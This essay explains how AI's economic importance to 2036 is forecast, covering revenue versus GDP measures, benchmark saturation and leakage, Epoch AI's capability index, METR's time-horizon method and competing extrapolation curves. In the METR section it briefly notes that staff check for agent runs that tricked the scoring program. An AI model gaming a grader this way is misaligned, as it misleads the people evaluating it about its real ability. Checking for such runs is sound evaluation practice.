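# Forecasting the economic importance of general AI products over ten years from their recent progress

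## What is being forecast and the steps of the forecast

A general AI product is built on one broadly capable AI model and sold for many kinds of work. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT are the best-known kind. Coding agents, another kind, carry out programming tasks over many steps using tools such as a code editor. Annual revenue from these products grew from almost nothing to well over $100 billion within about four years, while the range of work they can do widened. Economists, AI researchers and investors extrapolate from these trends to estimate how much of the economy AI could account for by about 2036.

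Forecasts of how much AI will add to growth over a decade range from 0.1 to 30 percent a year, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed five groups, including economists and AI company staff, whose forecasts fall between those extremes. The median respondent in each group expects US growth of 2.5 percent a year, compared with a usual medium-run baseline of 2.0 percent.

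Much of that gap is real disagreement about the technology. Some of it arises because forecasters give the same name to different quantities.

### From single-purpose systems to general products

In 2016, commercial AI systems were each built for one application area, such as image recognition, translation or strategic games. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a White House survey of the field by the National Science and Technology Council, called this "Narrow AI" and described remarkable progress in it. On a standard image test, the best error rate fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, below the human rate of 5 percent. But an image classifier could only classify images. In one of the Council's examples, a company that wanted to catch fraudulent log-ins would collect past log-ins, label each one as fraudulent or honest, and train a model that only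 judged new log-ins. Each further use seemed to need its own methods. The Council therefore saw no way to extend a narrow system into a general one, and expected general AI to be at least decades away.

The Council used "general AI" to mean a system at least as capable as a person across all cognitive tasks, but a general AI product does not have to meet that standard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, uses "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks and have no single specialised function. A single model trained on large and diverse data can summarise text or write computer code, for example. The category also includes video generators, robot controllers and AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules. Forecasts of revenue and adoption mostly concern language models and the agents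 that run on them.

Improving a general AI model can expand its market, because the new model can take on work that the previous one did badly, and existing subscribers can try it the same day. A better chess program, by contrast, is still worth only what people will pay for chess. The Safety Report estimates that developing a leading general system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but the developer can spread that cost over every use. Forecasting sales from capability therefore makes much more sense for general models than it did for image classifiers.

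### Five measures of economic importance

Suppose a firm called Quill operates in a country with a gross domestic product (GDP) of $1 trillion. Ten million people there each work 2,000 hours a year, and an hour of work costs an employer $30. Two million of them use Quill's office assistant to draft letters and reconcile accounts, and their employers pay $100 a year per user. These tasks used to take each user 150 hours a year and now take 50, all spent checking the assistant's work. Another five million people use a free version at home, and each would give it up only if paid at least $10 a month.

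| Measure | Calculation | Result | Size against the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 2 million users × $100 | $200 million | 0.02% of GDP |
| Value added | Revenue minus $120 million of computing and other bought inputs | $80 million | 0.008% of GDP |
| Rise in GDP that the product causes | 200 million hours saved × $30 | About $6 billion | 0.6% of GDP |
| Share of work tasks done by AI | 300 million hours of former work out of 20 billion | | 1.5% of working hours |
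| Unpriced benefit to users | 5 million users × $120 | $600 million | Equal to 0.06% of GDP, but outside it |

All five figures describe one product in one year, and a headline writer could honestly use any of them.

**Revenue and value added.** Revenue is what customers pay. Value added is revenue minus the cost of the inputs a firm buys from others, and it covers wages, profits and taxes. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the US agency that compiles GDP, gives the example of a baker, whose value added is the price of a cake minus the cost of the eggs and other inputs. Value added across all industries sums to GDP, while sales sum to more, because the eggs count in both the farmer's sales and the baker's.

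People still divide AI revenue by GDP. In *Random thoughts while gazing at the misty AI Frontier*, the investor Elad Gil took rumoured run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of about $30 billion each for OpenAI and Anthropic, divided it by US GDP of roughly $30 trillion, and put each company at 0.1 percent of GDP. This conveys scale reasonably well, but it overstates each company's share of GDP by whatever the company pays its suppliers. Investors also see a much looser number, the "total addressable market", which is roughly what a company could sell if it won every possible customer. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic put its own at $30 trillion, and quoted a sceptic who pointed out that all of US GDP is $32.5 trillion.

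There is no official figure to use instead. *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026) explains that BEA's tables have no separate product category for AI, so AI chips are grouped with other chips and AI software with other software. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) gives an unofficial estimate based on electricity use and the rental price of chips. It adds $110 billion of model training, which it treats as investment, to $164 billion of AI services, then subtracts about $23 billion for power and labour. The result is roughly $250 billion of "AI GDP" for the United States in 2025, a little under 1 percent of the economy. This is not value added as BEA defines it, because BEA includes wages and Korinek and McKelvey subtract them.

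**The rise in GDP that AI causes** is the difference between GDP with AI and GDP in the same year without it. Nobody can observe GDP without AI, so every estimate of the rise comes from a model. In Quill's country the rise is about $6 billion, or slightly less after subtracting the resources used to make the product. The rise also depends on what people do with the 200 million hours. GDP goes up if they spend the hours on other work of the same value, but it stays the same if they go home early, even though they are better off.

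Revenue is a poor guide to this number because it depends on how the seller and the customers divide the gain. If a rival forced Quill's price down to $10, revenue would fall by nine tenths but the hours saved would not change. If the rival then went bankrupt and Quill charged $1,000, which is still a bargain for 100 hours of labour, revenue would reach $2 billion although the number of letters written would be the same. At the original price, Quill's revenue is about 3 percent of the gain. This share is plausible, since William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators kept only around 3 percent of the total social returns from major technological advances in the later twentieth century.

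Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the price of AI output of constant quality falls about 94 percent a year, so a dollar buys about sixteen times as much as it did a year earlier. They measure quality by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, and warn that the link from benchmarks to economic value is uncertain. When prices fall this fast, a sector can produce far more each year while its share of spending hardly changes. A commentary in Gulf Times makes the same point about medicines, saying that when a drug comes off patent, its price falls towards the cost of making it and its contribution to measured GDP collapses, though the drug works as well as before.

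**The share of work tasks.** Forecasters confuse task exposure, which is the share of tasks that AI could do or substantially speed up, with the share of work that people actually do with AI. The second share is much smaller at present. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 1 to 7 percent of US working hours, based on self-reports. Neither share measures the gain in output. Quill's assistant handles 1.5 percent of the country's work but saves only 1 percent of working hours, because people still check the results, and it raises GDP by 0.6 percent.

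**Unpriced benefits.** Consumer surplus is the gap between what a product is worth to its users and what they pay for it. GDP mostly leaves it out. To measure it, Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed about 1,900 American users, asking whether they would give up all AI chat tools for a month for a sum drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The answers implied an average value of $124.50 per user per month. For 115 million users, that is $172 billion a year, compared with worldwide consumer revenue that they estimate at $14.2 billion. An update on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* page raises the estimate of the benefit to $183 billion for July 2026.

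I would treat the exact total as a rough estimate. Nobody in the survey had to give anything up, and the median user wanted only about $11, so most of the total comes from a minority with very high valuations. On the other hand, 12 percent refused even $500, and the calculation counts nothing above that amount. It still seems safe to conclude that free chat tools are worth far more to users than the accounts record.

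### Level and growth

Suppose AI makes GDP 10 percent higher in 2036 than it would otherwise have been. Over ten years, that is just under one percentage point of extra growth a year (1.0096^10 ≈ 1.10), so an economy that would have grown at 2 percent a year grows at nearly 3 percent. Unless something else changes, growth returns to 2 percent in 2037, and GDP stays 10 percent above its old path.

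Economists call this a level effect, as opposed to a growth effect, which is a lasting change in the growth rate. If the extra point continued, the gap would reach 21 percent after twenty years and 33 percent after thirty. The two effects look identical over a single decade, so a ten-year forecast can get the total right without showing what happens afterwards. AI Frontiers notes that earlier general technologies such as electrification mostly produced level effects, and that the case for a lasting acceleration depends on AI automating research. In the faster-adoption scenario from the consultancy Oxford Economics, the boost to world growth is largest during initial adoption and fades as adoption nears saturation.

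Confusing a ten-year total with an annual rate produces large errors. The AI Frontiers article describes a "25-fold difference" between forecasts of 0.71 percent and 18 percent, but the first is a total over ten years and the second is a rate for one year. If both are expressed as annual rates, the ratio is about 250.

The smaller number also refers to productivity, which adds to the confusion. Total factor productivity is output per unit of labour and capital combined, and many forecasts use it in place of GDP. For instance, the economic appendix of *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) lists an estimate for total factor productivity of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year over ten years. GDP can rise by more than total factor productivity, because higher productivity makes new investment worthwhile. Wages are 60 percent of GDP in Quill's country, so in the standard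 growth model a 0.6 percent gain in total factor productivity raises GDP there by 1 percent once firms have added equipment to match.

### Two routes from past progress to a forecast

A forecaster taking the long route estimates each step in the causal chain: what AI will be able to do, how much of that amounts to usable work, how many firms and people will adopt it, how much output that adds, and how that affects growth. In *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2025) arranges the available data in a similar "waterfall" from capabilities through productivity and adoption to wages and hiring. He also complains that most academic forecasts assume no growth in capabilities. These forecasts assume that AI will remain as it was in the year of writing for a decade.

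In the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), each year of progress in frontier models, the most capable at a given date, cut the time a task took by 8 percent. If that pace continues for five more years, to the midpoint of the decade, the average productivity gain on a task reaches 175 percent. The paper multiplies this gain by the 19.9 percent of tasks open to automation and by labour's 57 percent share of costs, which gives about 20 percent more output over ten years, or 1.8 percentage points a year.

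Two choices in that multiplication strongly affect the result. First, it has no term for adoption, so if firms used AI on only half of the suitable tasks, the answer would halve. Second, it multiplies by the gain in speed rather than by the share of time saved. A worker who is 175 percent more productive finishes the old task in 36 percent of the time, a saving of 64 percent. If 64 replaces 175, the total drops from 20 percent to about 7. The higher figure is right only if there is demand for nearly three times as much of what those tasks produce, with no fall in its value. Windfall Trust's *Brief #11* summarises a related distinction, drawn by Cunningham and Parker Whitfill of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, between speeding up the tasks that people used to do and raising the value of what they produce.

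The short route extrapolates revenue directly, without forecasting each step in the chain. Revenue already reflects capability, reliability and adoption, because customers weigh all of them before paying. *AI in 2030*, a report by the research institute Epoch AI, extrapolates the recent annual tripling of AI companies' revenue and forecasts hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. The forecast stops at 2030, and the same growth rate could not continue to 2036, because revenue that started at $100 billion and tripled every year would exceed today's world output, about $110 trillion, in the seventh year. Anyone who takes the short route over ten years therefore has to decide when growth will slow, and the past trend offers little help with that.

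The short route also ends in revenue, so converting its result to a GDP gain requires an assumption about what share of the gain AI companies keep. Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* calculates in the other direction, from economic gain to revenue, using numbers it calls speculative. If AI raised productivity by 10 percent on work that people can do remotely, which it takes to be about 20 percent of world output, the gain would be $2.2 trillion a year. If AI companies kept a tenth of that, their revenue would be $220 billion. If they kept Nordhaus's 3 percent instead, $220 billion in revenue would imply a gain of more than $7 trillion.

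This conversion lets a forecaster check one route against the other. For example, someone who expects AI revenue of $1 trillion a year and thinks sellers keep a tenth of the value must also expect AI to create $10 trillion of value a year, about 9 percent of current world output. They should be able to name the tasks that value would come from.

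## How a decade of widening ability is measured

A forecaster who takes the long route has to start with capability, which requires a record of what AI could do at each date and a number that makes the dates comparable. The record is fairly easy to compile, but the number is much harder to produce, and the two best-known attempts make the same few years of progress look quite different.

### What AI could do between 2016 and 2026

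By 2019 OpenAI's GPT-2 could continue almost any passage of text, though it often got the facts wrong. It scored 32.4 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from history to genetics and international law, where blind guessing earns 25 percent (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023. Researchers then wrote a harder exam of the same kind, Humanity's Last Exam. The top score on it rose from 13.4 percent in early 2025 to 44.7 percent by April 2026.

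The programming tasks that models can complete have grown in length from seconds of human work to days. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, could handle tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds. The best models of 2023 could do a few minutes' work, such as fixing a simple bug, and those of early 2026 could build a complete software library from scratch, which takes a person eight hours or more. The bug and library examples come from the explainer *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best public models were completing about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours.

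OpenAI's DALL·E generated pictures from written descriptions in 2021, and from 2023 the leading chat assistants accepted photographs alongside text. Researchers now test general models on questions that nobody built a classifier to answer, such as where a photograph was taken.

AI's mathematical ability improved late and then very fast. In late 2024 the best models solved under 2 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems from Epoch AI. In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By late 2026 AI systems were proving conjectures that had been open for decades.

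Medical diagnosis shows how much more a general AI system can cover than a specialized one. In 2016 Google researchers trained a model that detected diabetic eye disease about as well as ophthalmologists did, but it could read only photographs of retinas. In 2025 Microsoft tested MAI-DxO, a system that directs general language models to question a simulated patient and order tests, on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It diagnosed about 85 percent of them correctly, compared with 20 percent for physicians. The physicians had to work without reference books or colleagues, so the gap would be smaller in a real clinic. Still, the same system handled cases from across medicine.

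General models have also learned to operate a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday desktop tasks released in 2024, the best model at first completed 12 percent of the tasks, while people completed 72 percent. By early 2026 the leading models had roughly matched the human score.

People who list examples tend to pick striking ones, so I have no reason to think that other kinds of work moved at the same speed. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked for similar trends outside software, in fields that included computer use and self-driving, and found exponential improvement there too, but from very different levels. METR's methods page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, therefore warns that the length of task AI can manage probably varies by several orders of magnitude across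 economically valuable work.

### Why no single benchmark covers the decade

The most common problem is saturation, as MMLU shows. GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent, followed by GPT-4o with 88.7 percent in 2024 and GPT-4.1 with 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93 percent legitimately, and AI companies have stopped reporting the result. A forecaster who had only MMLU would see rapid progress up to 2023 and almost none afterwards, even though models went from fixing simple bugs to building whole software libraries in those later years.

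A benchmark also fails to distinguish between models when it is too hard for all of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that GPT-2 was far more capable than the original GPT, but both would score zero on FrontierMath. A benchmark registers progress only while models get some of its questions right and others wrong. For most benchmarks, that period lasts a few years at most, and sometimes only months.

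Test items also leak into training data, because developers train language models on text from the web, where researchers publish many benchmarks. A model may then recall an answer instead of working it out. OpenAI found parts of BIG-bench, a large benchmark, in GPT-4's training data and left it out of the reported results. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI checked for leakage by writing new school arithmetic problems to match a popular public set. Several models scored markedly lower on the new problems, but the strongest models of the time barely dropped. Leakage therefore explains part of some scores. It can especially distort trends, because a test that has been public for five years has had more time to leak than a new one. For this reason, METR keeps many of its tasks private and will run them only through model providers that do not retain the data.

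Even a secret test with plenty of headroom gives only a percentage, which can rank models but doesn't show how far apart they are in ability. On a test with fifty spelling questions and fifty contract law questions, a model can go from 0 to 50 percent by learning to spell, but it has to learn some law to reach 51 percent. That last point may represent more progress than the first fifty. Similarly, Humanity's Last Exam is clearly harder than MMLU, but scores on the two tests don't show how much harder.

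### The missing unit

General capability has no natural unit, a more basic problem that a better test would not fix.

AI models can usually only be ranked by capability, and a ranking alone can't show whether progress is speeding up. Temperature readings can show whether something is warming faster than before, because a rise of one degree is the same amount of warming at 5 degrees as at 50, and physics supplies an absolute zero. If one AI model beats another on nearly every test, it is safe to call it more capable, but any set of numbers that preserves the order will fit that evidence. For example, suppose four models are released a year apart, each better than the last. Progress across the same four models is steady if they are labeled 1, 2, 3 and 4, exponential if they are labeled 1, 2, 4 and 8, and about to stop if they are labeled 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875.

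Chess-style ratings can exaggerate how much better one model is than another at most work. The gap between two chess ratings gives the odds that one player beats the other, which is a good measure of ability in chess because being good at chess is more or less the same as winning. Most work is not a contest, so a model that outscores its rival on 99 coding problems out of 100 may still write programs that are only slightly better.

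Capability includes skills that can change independently, such as writing code and reading images, so any single measure of it has to weight them. People who choose different weights can disagree about which model is ahead and by how much.

I think a scale of AI capability can still be useful if it predicts something a forecaster cares about. IQ scores have the same defects, but they predict exam results and job performance moderately well. The argument does rule out saying that AI has become "twice as capable", or that progress is accelerating, without specifying the scale.

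### Joining many benchmarks into one index

Epoch AI's answer is to join the benchmarks together. Its Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on 41 benchmarks, and relies on the fact that many models have taken more than one of them. The statistical method comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

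expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is a slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. When C equals D, the expected score is 50 percent.

Two models that share no test can be placed on one scale if another model has taken both of their tests. Suppose that two tests both have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 50 percent on the first, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. It scores 27 percent on the second, which the formula converts into a shortfall of 10 points, so the second test is 10 points harder than the first. Model B has taken only the second test and scored 73 percent, which puts it 10 points above that test's difficulty and 20 points above model A. The formula predicts that B would score 88 percent on the first test.

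With real data, the links are slightly inconsistent, so Epoch AI estimates every capability, difficulty and slope at once and reports a 90 percent interval for each model. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10 and 90 percent, because scores near the floor or ceiling carry little information. Benchmarks of equal difficulty can have very different slopes. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but raising the expected score from 20 to 80 percent takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and only 13 on ARC-AGI.

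Epoch AI fixes the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so its zero and the size of a point are conventions. These scores therefore don't mean that GPT-5 is 15 percent more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, just as 23 degrees Celsius is not 15 percent hotter than 20.

The index solves the saturation problem because new benchmarks can take over from old ones. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit used no information about release dates or computing power, yet the capability of frontier models rose in nearly a straight line over time. The rise was about 0.55 units a year (95 percent interval 0.45 to 0.67), similar to the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. These are the paper's units, which differ from those of the current index.

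The ranking of the models is fairly reliable, but the distances between them depend on the S-shaped formula. Another curve could fit the scores about as well and give somewhat different gaps. Benchmark designers also tend to choose questions that separate the models available at the time, so the tests change as the models do. The estimates probably overstate the difficulty of the newest tests, because few models have done well on them yet.

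The other weak point is that the method reduces capability to a single number. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot capture capability and say they chose it for simplicity. Their prediction errors show some of what it misses. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that tests identifying where photographs were taken, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the photographs. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* extends the method to four separate skills, partly because some tests are trivial for people and hard for models, which a single scale of difficulty cannot represent. One axis seems good enough for tracking the frontier over several years, but it hides the differences between skills that matter for guessing which occupations AI will affect.

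### Measuring tasks in human hours

METR measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long those tasks take skilled humans. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50 percent.

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt each task as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours average to two hours. An AI agent then gets the same instructions and tries each task six times, and a program scores the results. Staff also check for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program instead of doing the task.

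METR then fits a curve that relates success to task length. In the notation of Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, if p is the probability of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success. It falls by β each time the task doubles in length, and α reflects how capable the model is.

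Suppose an agent faces fifteen tasks at each of six lengths and tries each task six times, which makes 90 runs per length.

| Time a person needs | Successful runs out of 90 | Success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 80 | 89% | 8 to 1 |
| 16 minutes | 72 | 80% | 4 to 1 |
| 32 minutes | 60 | 67% | 2 to 1 |
| 64 minutes | 45 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 128 minutes | 30 | 33% | 1 to 2 |
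| 256 minutes | 18 | 20% | 1 to 4 |

Each doubling of task length halves the odds of success, so β is ln 2, or about 0.69. The odds are even at 64 minutes, so that is the 50 percent time horizon. Since 64 is 2⁶, α is 6 ln 2, or about 4.16. An 80 percent success rate means odds of 4 to 1, which the agent reaches two doublings below 64 minutes, so its 80 percent time horizon is 16 minutes. Real results scatter around the curve.

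The 50 percent and 80 percent horizons differ widely. A table of METR's estimates on Wikiwand, a mirror of Wikipedia, gives GPT-4 a 50 percent horizon of 4 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 37 seconds. For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, the figures were 14.5 hours and 1 hour 3 minutes. The 80 percent horizon is more relevant to anyone who needs the work to be right four times out of five, and many buyers need greater reliability. METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the estimate.

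The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI agent can run unattended, as people often assume. Agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than the people did. Their chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. METR gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, which always succeeded on about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour problems in a row still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

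The people METR times are also capable newcomers to the project. Someone who works on it every day would probably finish sooner, so the horizon is shorter than it looks for an employer comparing the agent with existing staff.

### From two seconds to 27 hours

The estimates in the table come from several rounds of METR's work. The figures for 2023 to 2025 are from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

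| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
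| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Best public models | November 2026 | Up to 27 hours, on new tasks | |

In January 2026 METR expanded its original set of 170 tasks to 228. Nguyen and Fithian count 79 families of related tasks in the expanded set, nearly all in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest tasks take a person a few seconds and the hardest about 30 hours. For 29 percent of the tasks, METR had no valid human times and used an expert's estimate instead. Human times were scarcest for the long tasks, with METR having timed people on only five of the 31 expected to take eight hours or more.

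The choice of tasks affects the results. When METR moved to the larger set, its horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent. The estimated time for the horizon to double fell from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models since 2024. For 2019 to 2025 as a whole, it stayed at about 196 days.

Time horizon estimates also depend on statistical choices. In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and reduced the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to about 12. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that such choices matter more as models approach the top of the task set. ErnestScribbler's later re-analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), found that doubling times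 are much more robust than individual horizons.

The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. To put an upper limit on its estimate of a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the original estimate from 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20. By May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

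The obvious remedy is to use longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task costs $8,000 or more, and few good programmers can take a month away from their jobs. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours and easily cost more than a million dollars. That is over $300 an hour, which implies specialists paid much more than METR's minimum rate.

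The November 2026 update added longer tasks. On those with checkable answers, Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Faisal, in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), repeats a description of this as about a work week, although 27 hours is closer to three and a half eight-hour days. He also reports that most of the human times in the new set are estimates. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update also includes some tasks that call for judgement, and models do worse on these.

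The rise from 12 hours in February to 27 in November is a poor guide to the growth rate. It is little more than one doubling in nine months, whereas a 3.6-month doubling time would have raised 12 hours to about 68. The most likely explanation is that the two figures come from different tasks and that the February one was very uncertain. With the same doubling time, starting from the bottom of February's interval, 5.3 hours, gives 30 hours, close to what METR found in November.

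### One trend, two shapes

Lee notes that GPT-5's horizon of about three hours is 5,400 times GPT-2's two seconds, but he puts "harder" in quotation marks when he says that GPT-5's tasks are 5,400 times harder. He is right to be cautious, because the horizon is based on how long tasks take humans, and equal multiples of that time are not equal increases in difficulty for a model. Nguyen and Fithian used METR's data to estimate how difficult each task is for AI, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute tasks and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

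The horizon and the index nevertheless agree closely about which models are better. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from their capability score C to the logarithm of the time horizon on some models and tested it on others, where it accounted for 85 percent of the variation. In minutes, their conversion is

time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

GPT-5's score of 2.65 corresponds to a time horizon of about three hours, between METR's first estimate of 2.3 hours and its revised estimate of 3.6. A rise of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by e^(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6, each year, so it doubles about every four months.

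The same progress can appear as a straight line on Epoch AI's chart and an exponential curve on METR's, so whether someone expects steady or explosive improvement may depend on which chart they see. METR's scale has a practical advantage for economic forecasting because it uses hours of skilled work, which employers already pay for, whereas index points have no price.

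## Extending the capability trend

METR's record of time horizons covers less than eight years, from GPT-2's horizon of two seconds in February 2019 to the 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026. Extending it to 2036 requires choosing a curve. Several curves fit the past data about equally well, but their projections for 2036 differ by factors of thousands or more.

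### Three curves

In an exponential curve, the horizon doubles at a fixed interval. If H₀ is today's horizon and d is the doubling time, the horizon after a time t is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

METR originally estimated d at about seven months for models since 2019, and its latest estimate is about 3.6 months. The table starts from 27 hours and uses a work-year of 2,080 hours.

| Years after November 2026 | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
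|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 hours | 270 hours |
| 3 | 950 hours | 13 work-years |
| 5 | 5 work-years | 1,350 work-years |
| 10 | 1,900 work-years | 140 million work-years |

The last figure is roughly the amount of work the whole American workforce does in a year. Neither ten-year result makes literal sense, because one person can't work for 1,900 years, and a job that a team can divide up counts as many shorter tasks. A working life is about 40 work-years, so the measure stops meaning much at some point below that. The horizon passes 40 work-years in 2033 at the seven-month rate and in 2030 at the 3.6-month rate. If either rate held, the length of software tasks would stop limiting AI well before 2036.

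Either trend may not continue at its current rate. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation of AI progress by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives the rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long as it already has. By that rule, the long-run trend, which began in 2019, would last until about 2034, and the faster one, which began in 2024, only until about 2029.

In a faster-than-exponential curve, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If each takes a fraction r of the previous one, the formula becomes

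H(t) = H₀ / (1 − t/T)^k, where T = d/(1 − r) and k = ln 2 / ln(1/r)

and the horizon reaches infinity at time T. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and every later one takes 10 percent less than its predecessor. Then T is 36 months, and the horizon becomes infinite in November 2029. This is less absurd than it sounds. AI Futures Project expects some such shape because AI systems should eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, and no finite horizon could describe a system like that.

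*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* re-analyzes METR's data and defines a model's time horizon as the longest task on which the model is more reliable than METR's human testers, who also fail more often as tasks get longer. By this definition, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50 percent horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

The logistic curve, or S-curve, levels off at a ceiling K:

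H(t) = K / (1 + e^(−g(t − m)))

Here g sets the speed of growth and m is the midpoint, when the horizon has reached half its ceiling and is gaining hours fastest. Long before the midpoint, a logistic curve is almost identical to an exponential one, so early data are of very little use for estimating the ceiling.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four plausible curves to METR's expanded data and finds that they match the results equally well, with nearly identical scores for predictive accuracy, but give very different forecasts.

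### A plateau that failed to appear

Some researchers think the slowdown has already begun. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 frontier models, the newest from November 2025. It put the midpoint at June 6, 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. METR had also considered an S-curve, but found a midpoint far in the future.

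Later results can test the logistic forecast, because a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint. GPT-5, released two months after the midpoint, had a horizon of about 2.3 hours in METR's first estimate, so the ceiling should be no more than about 4.6 hours. Adjusting for METR's later, larger task set would raise it to about 7 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the paper, exceeded that ceiling with a horizon of about 12 hours, and the best public models reached 27 hours by November.

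The curve had looked convincing because of how the paper measured its fit. The curve's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but the paper measured errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. When errors are measured in hours, a modest miss on the newest model counts for far more than a hundredfold miss on GPT-2. Neither scale is obviously right, because capability has no natural unit, as Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026). Ge and colleagues themselves call the comparison unfair and present their curve as a plausible alternative rather than a forecast.

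They also offer a model in which a horizon is the product of two S-curves. One represents the base model, which learns by predicting text, and the other represents reasoning, the ability to work through a problem in writing before answering. Developers began training explicitly for reasoning with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. The fitted midpoints are November 2024 for the base model and June 2026 for reasoning. This model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

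Extending GPT-5's revised time horizon of 3.6 hours at the old rate of doubling every seven months gives about 16 hours for November 2026. This projection has been tested for only a few months, but so far it also looks too low. The measured figure was well above 16 hours, although METR had changed the tasks.

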